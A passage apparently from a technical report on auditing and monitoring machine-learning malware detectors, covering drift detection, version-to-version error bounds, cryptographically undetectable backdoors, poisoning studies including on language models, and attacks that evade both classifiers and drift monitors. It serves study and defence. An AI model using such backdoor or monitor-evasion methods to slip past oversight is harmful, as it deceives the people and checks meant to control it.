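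A low number of retrainings can also mean the detector is missing drift. Across all the settings tested, the outlier method avoided over 77% of retrainings on average, compared with about 65% at the balanced settings. Berruz Chungata and colleagues attribute the difference to settings that did not detect drift adequately. No setting would catch a pure concept shift, such as intruders adopting the support staff's remote-control program, if the mix of features stayed the same.

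The experiments leave considerable doubt about how well triggered retraining would work in a security product. They included no harmless apps, so the results give neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate, and they assumed that correct labels were available immediately. The researchers also tuned each model on its own test samples and describe the results as an upper bound. That tuning probably favoured retraining on every batch, since that policy always used a model tuned to the current test. But they also chose the drift detectors' settings with hindsight, which favoured retraining only when a detector signalled drift.

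When labels arrive as late as they do in practice, a drift signal may be more useful for choosing what to label than for triggering immediate retraining. In the March example, a signal in the first week would let analysts start examining unusual files a month before the measured miss rate rose. A sensible policy would be to retrain on a fixed schedule with a modest labelling budget, and to label and retrain sooner if a signal appears. Berruz Chungata and colleagues did not test this combination, but the fixed schedule would limit how long an outdated detector stayed in service after a missed signal.

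## Why an audit of one version does not vouch for the next

When a company retrains a detector, it replaces the version that the auditor examined. The auditor's verdict applies to the new version only to the extent that the old version's behaviour predicts the new one's.

### Trust and reliance

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, argue that it predicts too poorly for anyone to trust machine learning with security tasks. Their argument has four steps:

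1. Trusting a system means delegating a task to it with little or no control over how it does the task. This is justified only if one can soundly estimate how likely the system is to behave as expected, and how much is at risk if it does not.
2. That estimate rests on the system's past behaviour.
3. For a learning system under attack, past behaviour is a poor guide. It does not predict how the system will withstand new attacks, and it cannot rule out a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.
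4. Organisations should therefore keep control of these systems, and regulators should not use certification to encourage people to trust them.

Taddeo and colleagues use "reliance" to mean delegating a task while keeping some control over it, including the power to stop it. A company that lets a language model close alerts and never reviews them is trusting the model rather than relying on it. The company would be relying on the model if analysts reopened a sample of the closed alerts each day and could switch the model off. The model does the same work in both cases, so the argument does not oppose using machine learning.

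For critical infrastructure, they recommend that suppliers build models and curate data in-house, train the models against simulated attacks, and monitor them constantly, using a clone for comparison. They accept that all this may cost too much for ordinary companies.

The argument depends heavily on its definition of trust. Few certifiers would claim that a certified product never needs checking again. The argument is against certification that replaces monitoring, and it is compatible with a certificate that expires and requires monitoring.

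The third premise also goes further than the evidence for it. Taddeo and colleagues point out that learning systems are opaque, that attackers can hide what they have done, and that nobody can test every possible change to an input. Past behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide, but it can still be useful. Under some conditions, an auditor can calculate how much an old result still guarantees.

### A bound on the new version's error

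Suppose an auditor measured the error of version A on a set of labelled items, and the company now runs version B on current traffic. Let P be the distribution of the audited items and Q the distribution of the current ones. Then

error of B on Q ≤ error of A on P + D(A, B) + TV(P, Q).

- The error of a version is the share of items it classifies wrongly.
- D(A, B) is the share of audited items on which the two versions give different verdicts.
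- TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of labelled items. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

If B misclassifies an item from the audited data P, either A misclassifies it too or the two versions classify it differently. B's error on P is therefore at most A's error on P plus D(A, B). The probability of any set of items, including the set B misclassifies, differs between P and the current data Q by at most TV(P, Q). B's error on Q is therefore at most A's error on P plus D(A, B) plus TV(P, Q).

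The detector in the earlier example made about 10,000 errors in 10 million events, an error rate of 0.1%. Suppose its successor disagrees with it on 0.4% of the audited events, and the total variation distance is 1%. The successor's error rate is then at most 0.1% + 0.4% + 1% = 1.5%.

A team can measure the disagreement before release by running both versions on the audited items, without any new labels. The total variation distance is much harder to estimate. If a program classifies 60% of current items and 40% of audited ones as "current", the distance is at least 20%. But if the program cannot tell them apart, the team cannot conclude that the distance is small, because the program may be using the wrong features. The distance also covers labels, so comparing features alone can miss a concept shift.

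The bound treats every disagreement as a new error, although many may be corrections. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, separate the two. They call an item a negative flip if the old version classified it correctly and the new one does not. On the same data,

error of B = error of A + share of negative flips − share of corrections.

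Suppose version A catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and version B catches 80 that A missed but misses 40 that A caught. The miss rate falls from 10% to 6%, but 40 files that A blocked now get through. Attackers who kept those files can reuse them, changing them slightly if a signature blocks exact copies.

Ghiani and colleagues tested Android malware detectors that learn from each new batch of data without retraining on the whole archive. After updates, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware that the previous version had caught, which could happen even when average accuracy improved. Penalising the new model for departing from the old one's correct verdicts reduced these losses by up to half, and in most cases detection remained competitive. An auditor who compares only the two versions' average error would miss such losses.

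### Rare attacks disappear in the overall error

A maximum error of 1.5% allows 150,000 errors in 10 million events. Only 100 of the 10 million events are attacks, so the new version could miss every attack and stay within the limit. If it missed them all but raised the same false alarms as before, its overall error would rise only from 0.100% to 0.101%, and it would still agree with the old version on more than 99.999% of events.

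The auditor therefore has to apply the bound only to malicious items, using miss rates instead of overall error rates. Suppose the audited miss rate was 1% and the two versions disagree on 2% of the malicious test items. The table shows what happens when some attackers switch to a method the audit did not include.

| Share of attacks using the new method | Total variation distance | Highest possible miss rate |
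|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| One in ten | 10% | 13% |
| Half | 50% | 53% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the audit provides no protection. A new method may not always succeed, so the true miss rate may be well below the bound. But attackers choose their methods and have good reason to prefer ones that the new version misses.

Unlike attackers, most people who send harmless items are not trying to cause errors. The mix of harmless items still changes over time, but usually nobody is steering it towards the detector's weak points. An auditor can therefore treat a finding about the false-alarm rate as valid for longer than one about the miss rate.

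### What random tests can show

If a defence fails on a share p of items, the probability that it passes n independent random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this is about 5% when p is about 0.1%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials.

The result applies only to the population the tester sampled. If the tester drew 3,000 random events from the earlier stream, there would be a 97% chance that none was an attack, in which case the test would measure only false alarms. To bound the miss rate, the tester needs 3,000 known attacks, and the result then applies to attacks like those.

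Random tests are almost useless for finding a backdoor with a secret trigger. Suppose an attacker has made a detector pass any file that contains a particular random 64-bit value in a particular place. An unrelated file has roughly a one in 18 quintillion chance of containing that value there, so even billions of random tests would be very unlikely to find the backdoor. But the attacker puts the value in every malicious file they send, so the detector passes all of them.

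*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside company. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on random applicants, but the company could still charge customers to learn a tiny change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

Such a backdoor adds almost nothing to the disagreement term in the three-term bound, because the clean and backdoored versions agree on ordinary items. The danger appears in the data term only once the attacker starts using the trigger. A system may also behave differently in testing than in use, and no sample size corrects for that.

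### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that finding the trigger can be infeasible even for a tester who searches for it instead of sampling at random. In their definition, a malicious trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input to reverse the classifier's output. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one.

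The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure, and that a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot detect it. The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

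The construction uses a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. Applied to a malware detector, it would work like this:

1. The supplier trains the detector honestly.
2. They add a routine that treats one part of each file as a message and another part as its signature, and checks whether the two match.
3. If they do not match, the detector gives its usual verdict. An ordinary file has a negligible chance of matching.
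4. An attacker with the secret key signs a malicious file, and the routine changes the verdict to "harmless".

A tester who could query both the clean and the backdoored detector still could not feasibly find a file that they classify differently. Capturing some signed files would not help anyone sign a new one. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the routine that checks signatures, so an expert who inspected the network might find it.

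Their second theorem covers testers who have the complete model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer fills the network's hidden layer with random numbers and fits only the output layer. A malicious trainer draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The trainer otherwise follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data, so checking the code and data would not reveal the tampering.

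This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature-based one. Its key is a fixed vector that the attacker adds to the input, so someone who obtains both the original and the altered input can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. In malware detection, the attacker would also have to turn the altered features into a working file, which Pierazzi and colleagues showed is a separate problem.

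Both theorems require a dishonest trainer, or at least someone who can tamper with training. The results for fully inspected models also cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a further weakness in the random-features construction, which is that someone without the key can efficiently produce even stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

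Their own construction works in deep networks. The trainer can add a secret vector to any input to get a distant input that produces almost the same output, while nobody without the vector can feasibly find a comparable pair. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer values, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

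Bogdanov and colleagues measure detectability by the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, including all their weights. This distance limits a tester's advantage, even with unlimited computing power, and shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n). At a hundredfold compression, √(m/n) is 0.1, before constants and logarithmic factors, so the guarantee is strong only when the first layer discards a great deal of information. The guarantee also does not apply to the decision trees that many malware detectors use.

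An outsider who can only poison training data has less power than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who convey the trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

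Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When recovering the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

This helps a defender who already suspects a backdoor more than one looking for evidence of one, because examples of the trigger usually come from simulated attacks or investigations of real ones. The proof also appears not to cover Severi and colleagues' attack, which hid a trigger in correctly labelled harmless files, because the training files and the later malicious ones came from different distributions.

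### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Retraining a supplied model on the customer's own data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a malicious supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A customer who checked would probably notice that the weights had not changed, but one who assumed the retraining had worked would still have the backdoor.

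The customer can also provide the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure. This is expensive, and it works best when the supplier contributes only computing power. If the customer is also paying for the supplier's expertise, they may not be able to specify the procedure in advance.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, which it compares to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. Suppose a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, gives wrong answers for a random 15% of its inputs. To find x + y, the user chooses a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two answers. At least one of the three answers is wrong at most about 45% of the time, so the result is right more often than not. Repeating this with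 new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

An attacker gains almost nothing by sabotaging the answer for one particular pair of numbers, because the program hardly ever receives that pair. The user needs to know how the right answers relate to one another, but not which answers are wrong.

For machine learning, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results when the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest random sample. Their methods need only query access to the model, not its weights.

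In the basic linear method, the supplied model has to be about 20n times as accurate as the answer the user wants, where n is the number of features. With 100 features, an answer accurate to within one unit requires a model that is usually accurate to within 0.0005 units. An improved method loses less accuracy but assumes that errors in the ground-truth labels are random rather than malicious.

Malware analysts cannot yet use these results to clean a detector. Nobody has shown that the line between malicious and harmless files follows one of these simple functions. The proofs also assume that the attacker controls only the model, not the data or its correct labels, but in security, attackers also write the malicious files.

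### Frozen models, human analysts and certified robustness

A company can avoid disagreement between versions by freezing a model and signing it digitally, so that staff can verify that they are running the one the auditor examined. The signature should also cover the thresholds, rules and prompts. But freezing a model preserves any backdoor in it and does not stop the data from changing. Saul and colleagues' decision tree stayed the same for a year while its miss rate more than tripled.

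Companies that use a supplier's model over the internet often cannot keep it on a fixed version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked language models to make investment decisions about startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the same service. The fourth kept its name but behaved significantly differently, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before changing or retiring models.

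One surviving model is very little evidence, and the study examined bias, not security. But it does show that a model's name alone doesn't identify what an auditor tested. A security team could at least ask its supplier to attach a version number to every response.

Facchini also found that every model, old or new, favoured elite graduates, though by different amounts. Bad audit results may carry over to new versions more reliably than good ones. For example, Li and colleagues' strongest attack defeated every monthly update of their undefended malware detector. Auditors should assume a weakness found in one version remains in the next until a test shows otherwise, but they need new evidence to pass the next version.

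Auditors could also define in advance which updates leave an audit's findings valid. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies this for fairness audits. It criticises an earlier rule that accepts an updated model only if it remains consistent with a chosen set of labelled examples, because the rule excludes most meaningful updates. The same problem applies to malware detectors, since an update that never changed a classification would be pointless.

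Ordinary software also changes, and human analysts get tired, change jobs and sometimes take bribes, which weakens any claim that machine-learning defences are unique. But organisations test software updates and supervise staff, so the comparison also supports controlling these defences. The differences are of degree. An engineer can often read what a software update changed, whereas retraining can alter the verdict on any file. Copies of a model also all have the same blind spots, unlike analysts, and an attacker who obtains a copy can search for them in private, as Skylight's researchers did with Cylance.

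Certified robustness is an exception to the second premise because it rests on a proof instead of a track record. A certificate guarantees that no change below a stated size can alter the verdict on a given item. One method, randomised smoothing, runs the classifier on many slightly altered copies of the item and combines the results. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that smoothing can stop small changes to an item from triggering a backdoor, even in a maliciously designed model, although accuracy falls as the copies are altered more.

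Smoothing guarantees a stable verdict only for changes up to a certain size. An attacker who knows that size can make a larger change, and the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues added many features at once. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a malicious trainer can corrupt the verdicts on a whole group of similar inputs, in which case smoothing would reliably return the wrong answer.

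Some guarantees can survive retraining. A monotonic classifier, for example, resists padding as long as each new version keeps its constraint on added features. An auditor can check the constraint on every release without collecting new malware, but still needs a new test to measure how much malware each version misses.

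## Statistical monitoring of behaviour, and attacks that try to escape it

Security teams can compare a defence's recent inputs, scores and alerts with those from a reference period to look for drift without waiting for labels.

### What a team can measure

| Measurement | Labels needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values of incoming items | None | A change in what the same features mean |
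| The detector's scores | None | Changes that cancel out or leave scores as they were |
| Number of alerts | None | Attacks that raise no alert |
| Share of alerts that analysts close as false | For alerts only | Missed attacks |
| Miss rate and false-alarm rate | For all items, or a sample | Recent changes, because labels arrive late |

Monitoring every feature separately produces too many alarms. A Windows malware detector may use 2,381 features, and testing each one at the 5% level would give about 119 false alarms per check if nothing had changed. Many real changes in features also have no effect on any verdict.

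Teams can instead monitor the detector's score, which condenses all the features into one number. This simplifies the comparison but can hide a change, for example if attackers lower the scores of malicious files in the same week that a software update raises the scores of harmless ones.

### Measuring the difference between two periods

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

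D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

F(x) is the share of reference items that score x or less, and G(x) is the same share for current items. If both periods contain n independent items from the same distribution, D exceeds about 1.36√(2/n) 5% of the time.

The population stability index (PSI) divides the scores into bins and adds up the differences:

PSI = sum over bins b of (c_b − r_b) ln(c_b / r_b).

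Here r_b and c_b are the shares of reference and current items that fall in bin b. By a common convention, a PSI below 0.1 is negligible and one above 0.25 is large.

In this invented example, the detector has started to give higher scores:

| Score | Reference items | Current items | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |

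The PSI is 0.047, which is negligible by the usual convention. The cumulative shares differ by 0.10 at a score of 0.3, so D is at least 0.10. With 1,000 items in each period, the 5% threshold for D is 0.061, so the KS test raises an alarm. With 100 items in each period, the threshold is 0.19, and a gap of 0.10 would not trigger an alarm.

The two measures disagree because the KS test assesses whether chance could explain a difference, while PSI measures how large the difference is. The number of items scoring above 0.7 has risen by 50%, which could matter a great deal to the analysts who read the alerts.

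### A small attack in a large stream

If an attack alters 0.1% of traffic and nothing else changes, the share of items below any given score shifts by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the underlying KS distance is at most 0.001. That is below the 5% significance threshold until each period contains about 3.7 million items. With fewer items, random variation easily hides the attack.

In the earlier example, only 100 of the 10 million daily events were attacks. If attackers disguised all of them, the KS distance would be at most 0.00001, and detecting the change would require about 37 billion events in each period, or ten years of traffic. Counting alerts would hardly help either, because the daily number would fall from 10,099 to 10,000, and random variation alone would typically move it by about 100.

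Collecting more data has a drawback, because with millions of items in each period, the KS test also detects harmless differences, such as those between weekday and weekend traffic.

Monitoring a smaller group of items can reveal a small attack sooner. If the altered items made up 10% of scripts attached to emails, the KS distance within that group could be as large as 0.1, and about 370 scripts in each period might be enough to detect it. But the team has to know which groups to monitor, and each additional group adds a test that can give a false alarm.

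### Testing every week without constant false alarms

A team that tests one quantity every week at the 5% level will probably get a false alarm within a year, even if nothing changes. If the 52 tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%,

and the average number is 2.6.

The team could divide the 5% equally among the 52 tests, giving each a significance level just under 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5% or less. However, it raises the KS threshold by 44%, so each period needs about twice as many items to detect the same difference. The team also has to decide in advance how many tests it will run. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that repeating any fixed-sample test over an unlimited stream eventually produces a false alarm.

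Confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that the usual intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand. A team that recalculates an interval every day and acts as soon as it looks bad cannot rely on the stated 95% coverage.

Sequential tests avoid this problem by accumulating evidence in a way that stays valid at every look. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and repeatedly bets that the data has changed. Each new item multiplies the gambler's money by a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) calls this multiplier an e-value. If M is the gambler's money after any number of bets, Ville's inequality states that

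P(M ever exceeds 1/α) ≤ α.

With α at 5%, the team raises an alarm if the £1 ever grows to more than £20. If nothing changes, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

For example, suppose 10% of scores were above 0.7 in the reference period, and the gambler bets that the share has risen to 20%. Each score above 0.7 doubles the money, and each lower score multiplies it by 8/9. If the share is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the game is fair. If the share has risen to 20%, the money typically reaches £20 after about 70 items.

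This simple version is slow to detect a change after a long stable period, because the gambler loses most of the money before the change happens. A change after 1,000 stable items would take about 900 more to detect. The team could instead divide the pound equally among 1,000 gamblers who each start betting at a different item. The one who starts when the change happens has to turn a tenth of a penny into £20, which takes about 220 items.

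Farran's monitor also combines many bets. On an artificial benchmark, its detection rates were competitive with the strongest alternatives, but it took much longer to detect drift that affected only part of the data. This delay matters in security because attackers usually alter only a small part of the traffic. The monitor also has to wait for labels, because it compares predictions with real outcomes.

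A sequential test limits only false alarms caused by chance. If a company installs new mail software, the data really has changed, and the test may correctly raise an alarm about something harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore proposes testing for changes that significantly increase the model's errors and ignoring the rest. That would prevent many unnecessary investigations, but measuring errors requires labels. The gambling example also treats items as independent, whereas one phishing campaign may send thousands of nearly identical messages.

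### Choosing the reference period

A team can compare current data with a fixed period or with the recent past. Suppose an attacker shifts the distribution of scores by a KS distance of 0.01 each week, always in the same direction. With 10,000 items a week, the 5% significance threshold is about 0.019, so most comparisons with the previous week would raise no alarm. After ten weeks, the distance from the starting point could be 0.10, about five times the threshold.

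A reference sample that keeps growing has a similar problem. According to *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), a standard sequential method adds each new item to the reference sample, so after a change, the new kind of item accumulates there and starts to look normal. The paper's alternative keeps the sample fixed and adjusts the calculation so that the limit on false alarms still holds.

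A fixed reference sample resists the gradual attacks that Kloft and Laskov studied, but ordinary software also changes, and these harmless changes will eventually trigger an alarm. Teams can also compare behaviour with recent data, which helps them date sudden changes, and keep the fixed sample to help them find slow ones.

### How Transcend selects unusual items

Transcend, a system from 2017, examines each item separately instead of comparing whole periods. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, put it on a firmer theoretical basis and developed a faster version called Transcendent. It works alongside an existing classifier:

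1. The classifier labels a new item malicious or harmless.
2. The system calculates a nonconformity score α, which shows how poorly the item fits that class. For a linear classifier, an item close to the boundary between the classes fits poorly.
3. It compares α with the scores of known items from the same class. The p-value is the share of those items that fit equally badly or worse.
4. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, the system rejects the classifier's verdict and quarantines the item for inspection.

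In symbols, if S is the set of scores for the known items,

p = (number of scores in S that are at least α) / (number of scores in S).

Suppose the classifier labels an app harmless, but only 30 of 1,000 known harmless apps fit that class at least as badly. The app's p-value is 0.03. If apps labelled harmless are inspected when their p-value is below a threshold of 0.05, an analyst inspects this one.

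The classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for the p-value. A classifier trained on two classes divides 100% between them, so it can assign 95% to one even when the item resembles neither. Each p-value compares the item with members of a single class, so such an item can have low p-values for both.

Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on 259,235 Android apps. They trained the classifier DREBIN on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, without retraining. DREBIN's average monthly F1 was between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on how they divided the training data. For the apps that Transcendent did not quarantine, F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95. When they instead used DREBIN's own confidence to choose which apps to quarantine, F1 was only between 0.39 and 0.53.

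Two of the three versions that Barbero and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0 on quarantined apps in every month. They conclude that DREBIN would have misclassified every app in quarantine, but an F1 of 0 shows only that it would have missed all the quarantined malware. F1 does not count harmless apps that the classifier judged correctly, so the quarantine may have included some of these, which analysts would have inspected unnecessarily.

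The researchers set the thresholds to quarantine less than 15% of apps at the start. The number quarantined later rose, averaging about 26 a day, well below the estimated 80 apps an average company can label daily. But a working feed is much larger than a sample of apps. If it carried 10 million events a day, quarantining 15% would set aside 1.5 million daily, and a team would need automatic checks to deal with most of them.

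A rising quarantine rate can also be an early sign that a classifier is becoming outdated. Barbero and colleagues recommend using it this way so that engineers have time to act before the classifier's errors reach users.

### How CADE measures distance from a class

CADE uses a neural network to learn which differences between items matter. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, designed it partly because simple distances become unreliable when items have thousands of features. It selects items as follows:

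1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data, learns to reduce each training item to a short list of numbers and reconstruct the original from it. Training also moves compressed items from the same class closer together and pushes those from different classes apart.
2. CADE averages the compressed items in each class to find the centre of the class.
3. For each class, it calculates the median distance m from an item to the centre, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much those distances vary.
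4. It compresses a new item, measures its distance d from each centre and calculates A = |d − m| / MAD.
5. If A is greater than 3.5 for every class, CADE flags the item as drifting.
6. It ranks flagged items by distance from the nearest centre, so that analysts can start with the most unusual.

Suppose m is 1.0 and MAD is 0.2 for harmless files, and 2.0 and 0.5 for malicious ones. A new file lies 1.9 from the harmless centre and 4.0 from the malicious one, so its scores are 4.5 and 4.0, and CADE flags it. If the file were only 3.0 from the malicious centre, its malicious score would be 2.0, and CADE would treat it as an ordinary member of that class.

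Yang, Guo and colleagues mainly tested whether CADE could recognise malware families absent from its training data. They removed each of eight Android families from the training set in turn and tried to find its members among later samples. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, against 0.80 for Transcend. Barbero and colleagues object that this comparison used an arbitrary nonconformity score for Transcend and left out its thresholds.

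In a test on Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon, CADE trained on 10 families and detected members of 153 of the 160 new ones. When it trained on 15 families, its F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.87, largely because some new variants of known families differed more from the earlier samples than the unfamiliar families did. Yang, Guo and colleagues counted these variants as false alarms, although an analyst might well want to see them. Every file in this test was malware, so the results do not show how often CADE would flag harmless files.

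They also tested CADE on changes within existing classes, by training a detector on one collection of Android apps and testing it on another. After they labelled 150 apps that CADE selected and added them to the training data, the detector's F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.92. Transcend's selections never raised it above 0.76. But the test followed the design of Transcend's original evaluation, which Barbero and colleagues criticise because combining two collections produces a larger and more sudden change than natural drift. CADE may have less of an advantage when software changes gradually.

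### Evading a detector without causing visible drift

Neither system was originally tested against attackers who knew about it. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) studied whether altered malware could evade a classifier while keeping drift signals low. They used BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows files, and trained a neural network that classified more than 95% of unaltered test files correctly.

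The attacker had full access to the classifier and could change each feature by a limited amount. Some versions of the attack penalized changes that made the malware differ too much from the original. Acharya and Zhang then compared the classifier's scores for the malware before and after it was changed.

When the limit on changes was very small, the classifier let through about 3.1% of the altered malware. Penalising the size of the changes did not make the attack more successful, but it reduced the KS distance from 0.018 to 0.012, which made the attack harder to detect. A KS test at the 5% level would need about 11,000 malware samples in each period to detect the larger distance and about 25,000 to detect the smaller one.

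Larger changes let much more malware through but also caused more drift. The table shows results for three higher limits, measured in standard deviations of each feature. The PSI values are averages.

| Limit on each feature | Malware passed, no penalty | PSI | Malware passed, penalty on size of changes | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.10 | 2.6% | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 22.4% | 0.33 | 2.9% | 0.07 |
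| 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.51 | 3.1% | 0.08 |

The trade-off varied between attacks. A penalty on differences between whole groups of malware made the attack more visible at the very small limit. At a limit of 0.2, however, the attack with this penalty got 95% of malware through with a PSI of 0.33, so it was more successful and less visible than the 72% attack in the table. A PSI of 0.33 is still large by the usual convention.

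The 3% success rate may include little or no real evasion. Acharya and Zhang count all altered malware that the classifier misses, but they do not report how much of it the classifier missed before alteration. A classifier with 95% accuracy could easily miss 3% of malware without any attack.

Other features of the experiment make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and changed only lists of feature values. Nobody built working programs with those values, a step that Pierazzi and colleagues showed can be a serious obstacle.

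But the experiment also makes the attack look easier to detect, because the comparison includes only malware and the attacker altered all of it. A real monitor receives mostly harmless items and cannot separate out the malware that the classifier misses. If the altered malware made up 0.1% of traffic and the bins were the same, the PSI for all traffic would be at most a thousandth of the malware-only value. Even the attack with a PSI of 0.51 would then produce at most about 0.0005. An attacker who sends only a little malware may therefore not need to limit how much they alter it.

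### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

Systems that examine individual items are less affected by dilution, because one unusual file can stand out among millions of ordinary ones. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier paired with a drift detector, either CADE or Transcendent. The defender inspected the 500 items that the detector ranked as most unusual in a month of new data. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware as benign and the detector did not rank it among those 500.

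The attacker knew 10% of the defender's original training data and used it to build substitute models. The attacker could increase feature values but not reduce them, and on Windows files could change only the 17 features that Severi and colleagues had altered. One set of changes had to work on all the malware.

The classifier alone offered little protection. On Windows malware, an attacker using a substitute classifier succeeded about 78% of the time under the smallest limit on changes and almost 100% under the largest. When the defender added CADE, however, increasing already large changes could reduce the attack's overall success.

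The classifier checks which side of a boundary a file falls on, while CADE measures how far the file is from the centres of the known classes. If both placed files on a line, the harmless files might be centred at 0 and the malicious files at 10, with the classifier's boundary at 5. Moving a malicious file from 10 to 1 would put it among ordinary harmless files. Moving it to −10 would put it even further onto the harmless side of the boundary, but also far from both centres, so it would probably be near the top of CADE's list. In the experiments, very large feature values produced combinations that were absent from CADE's training data, and its autoencoder placed them far from the harmless centre.

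Transcendent lacked this advantage because in this study it measured how well a file fitted its class by its distance from a boundary. A file at −10 is 15 units from the boundary, so it looks like an especially typical harmless file. Large changes designed to fool a classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. This weakness comes from the choice of nonconformity score, and Barbero and colleagues list distance from a class centre as another option, which might make such files easier to detect.

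Yang, Lie and Papernot also tested backdoor poisoning with correctly labelled harmless files, as Severi and colleagues had done. Even with only 100 poisoned Windows files, the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time against the classifier alone, and adding more files generally raised that rate or left it close to 100%. When the attack also had to get past CADE, adding more poisoned files could make it less successful.

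The researchers attribute this to CADE's autoencoder, which has to keep enough information about each file to reconstruct it and so places different files in different positions. As more poisoned files enter the training data, the space near the harmless centre becomes crowded, and the autoencoder moves files with the trigger further away. In one test with a small autoencoder, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised the average distance of triggered files from the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33.

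A defender cannot rely on this effect. With a larger autoencoder and the same Windows data, the triggered files were slightly closer to the harmless centre after 1,000 poisoned files than after 100. On Android apps, the distance from the centre increased for some attacks even with the larger autoencoder. An attacker who knows that large changes attract attention can also use smaller ones.

The number of inspections may matter more than the choice of drift detector. The 500 inspected items were about 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of its Android apps. In a stream of 10 million events a day, inspecting 500 would cover only 0.005%. An attacker might also fill the inspection list with strange but harmless files, pushing the real malware below the cut-off. Yang, Lie and Papernot did not test this attack. Defenders could make it harder by limiting how many files from one source can appear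 on the list.

### What a drift alarm shows

An alarm from a KS test or a sequential test means that current data differs from the reference by more than chance would easily explain. A flag from Transcend or CADE means that an item is unlike the data the system learned from. Yang, Guo and colleagues name three possible causes of drift: attackers changing their methods, ordinary changes in behaviour, and undiscovered bugs in the system.

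A monitor cannot distinguish these causes if they have the same effect on the values it measures. If a new version of an office program and a disguised attack produced exactly the same distribution of scores, any test that used only those scores would be equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. A more sensitive test would detect both sooner but still could not tell them apart.

Harmless changes are also likely to cause most alarms. If software updates and seasonal changes trigger 20 alarms a year and attacks trigger one, fewer than 5% of alarms come from attacks, even if random variation never triggers an alarm.

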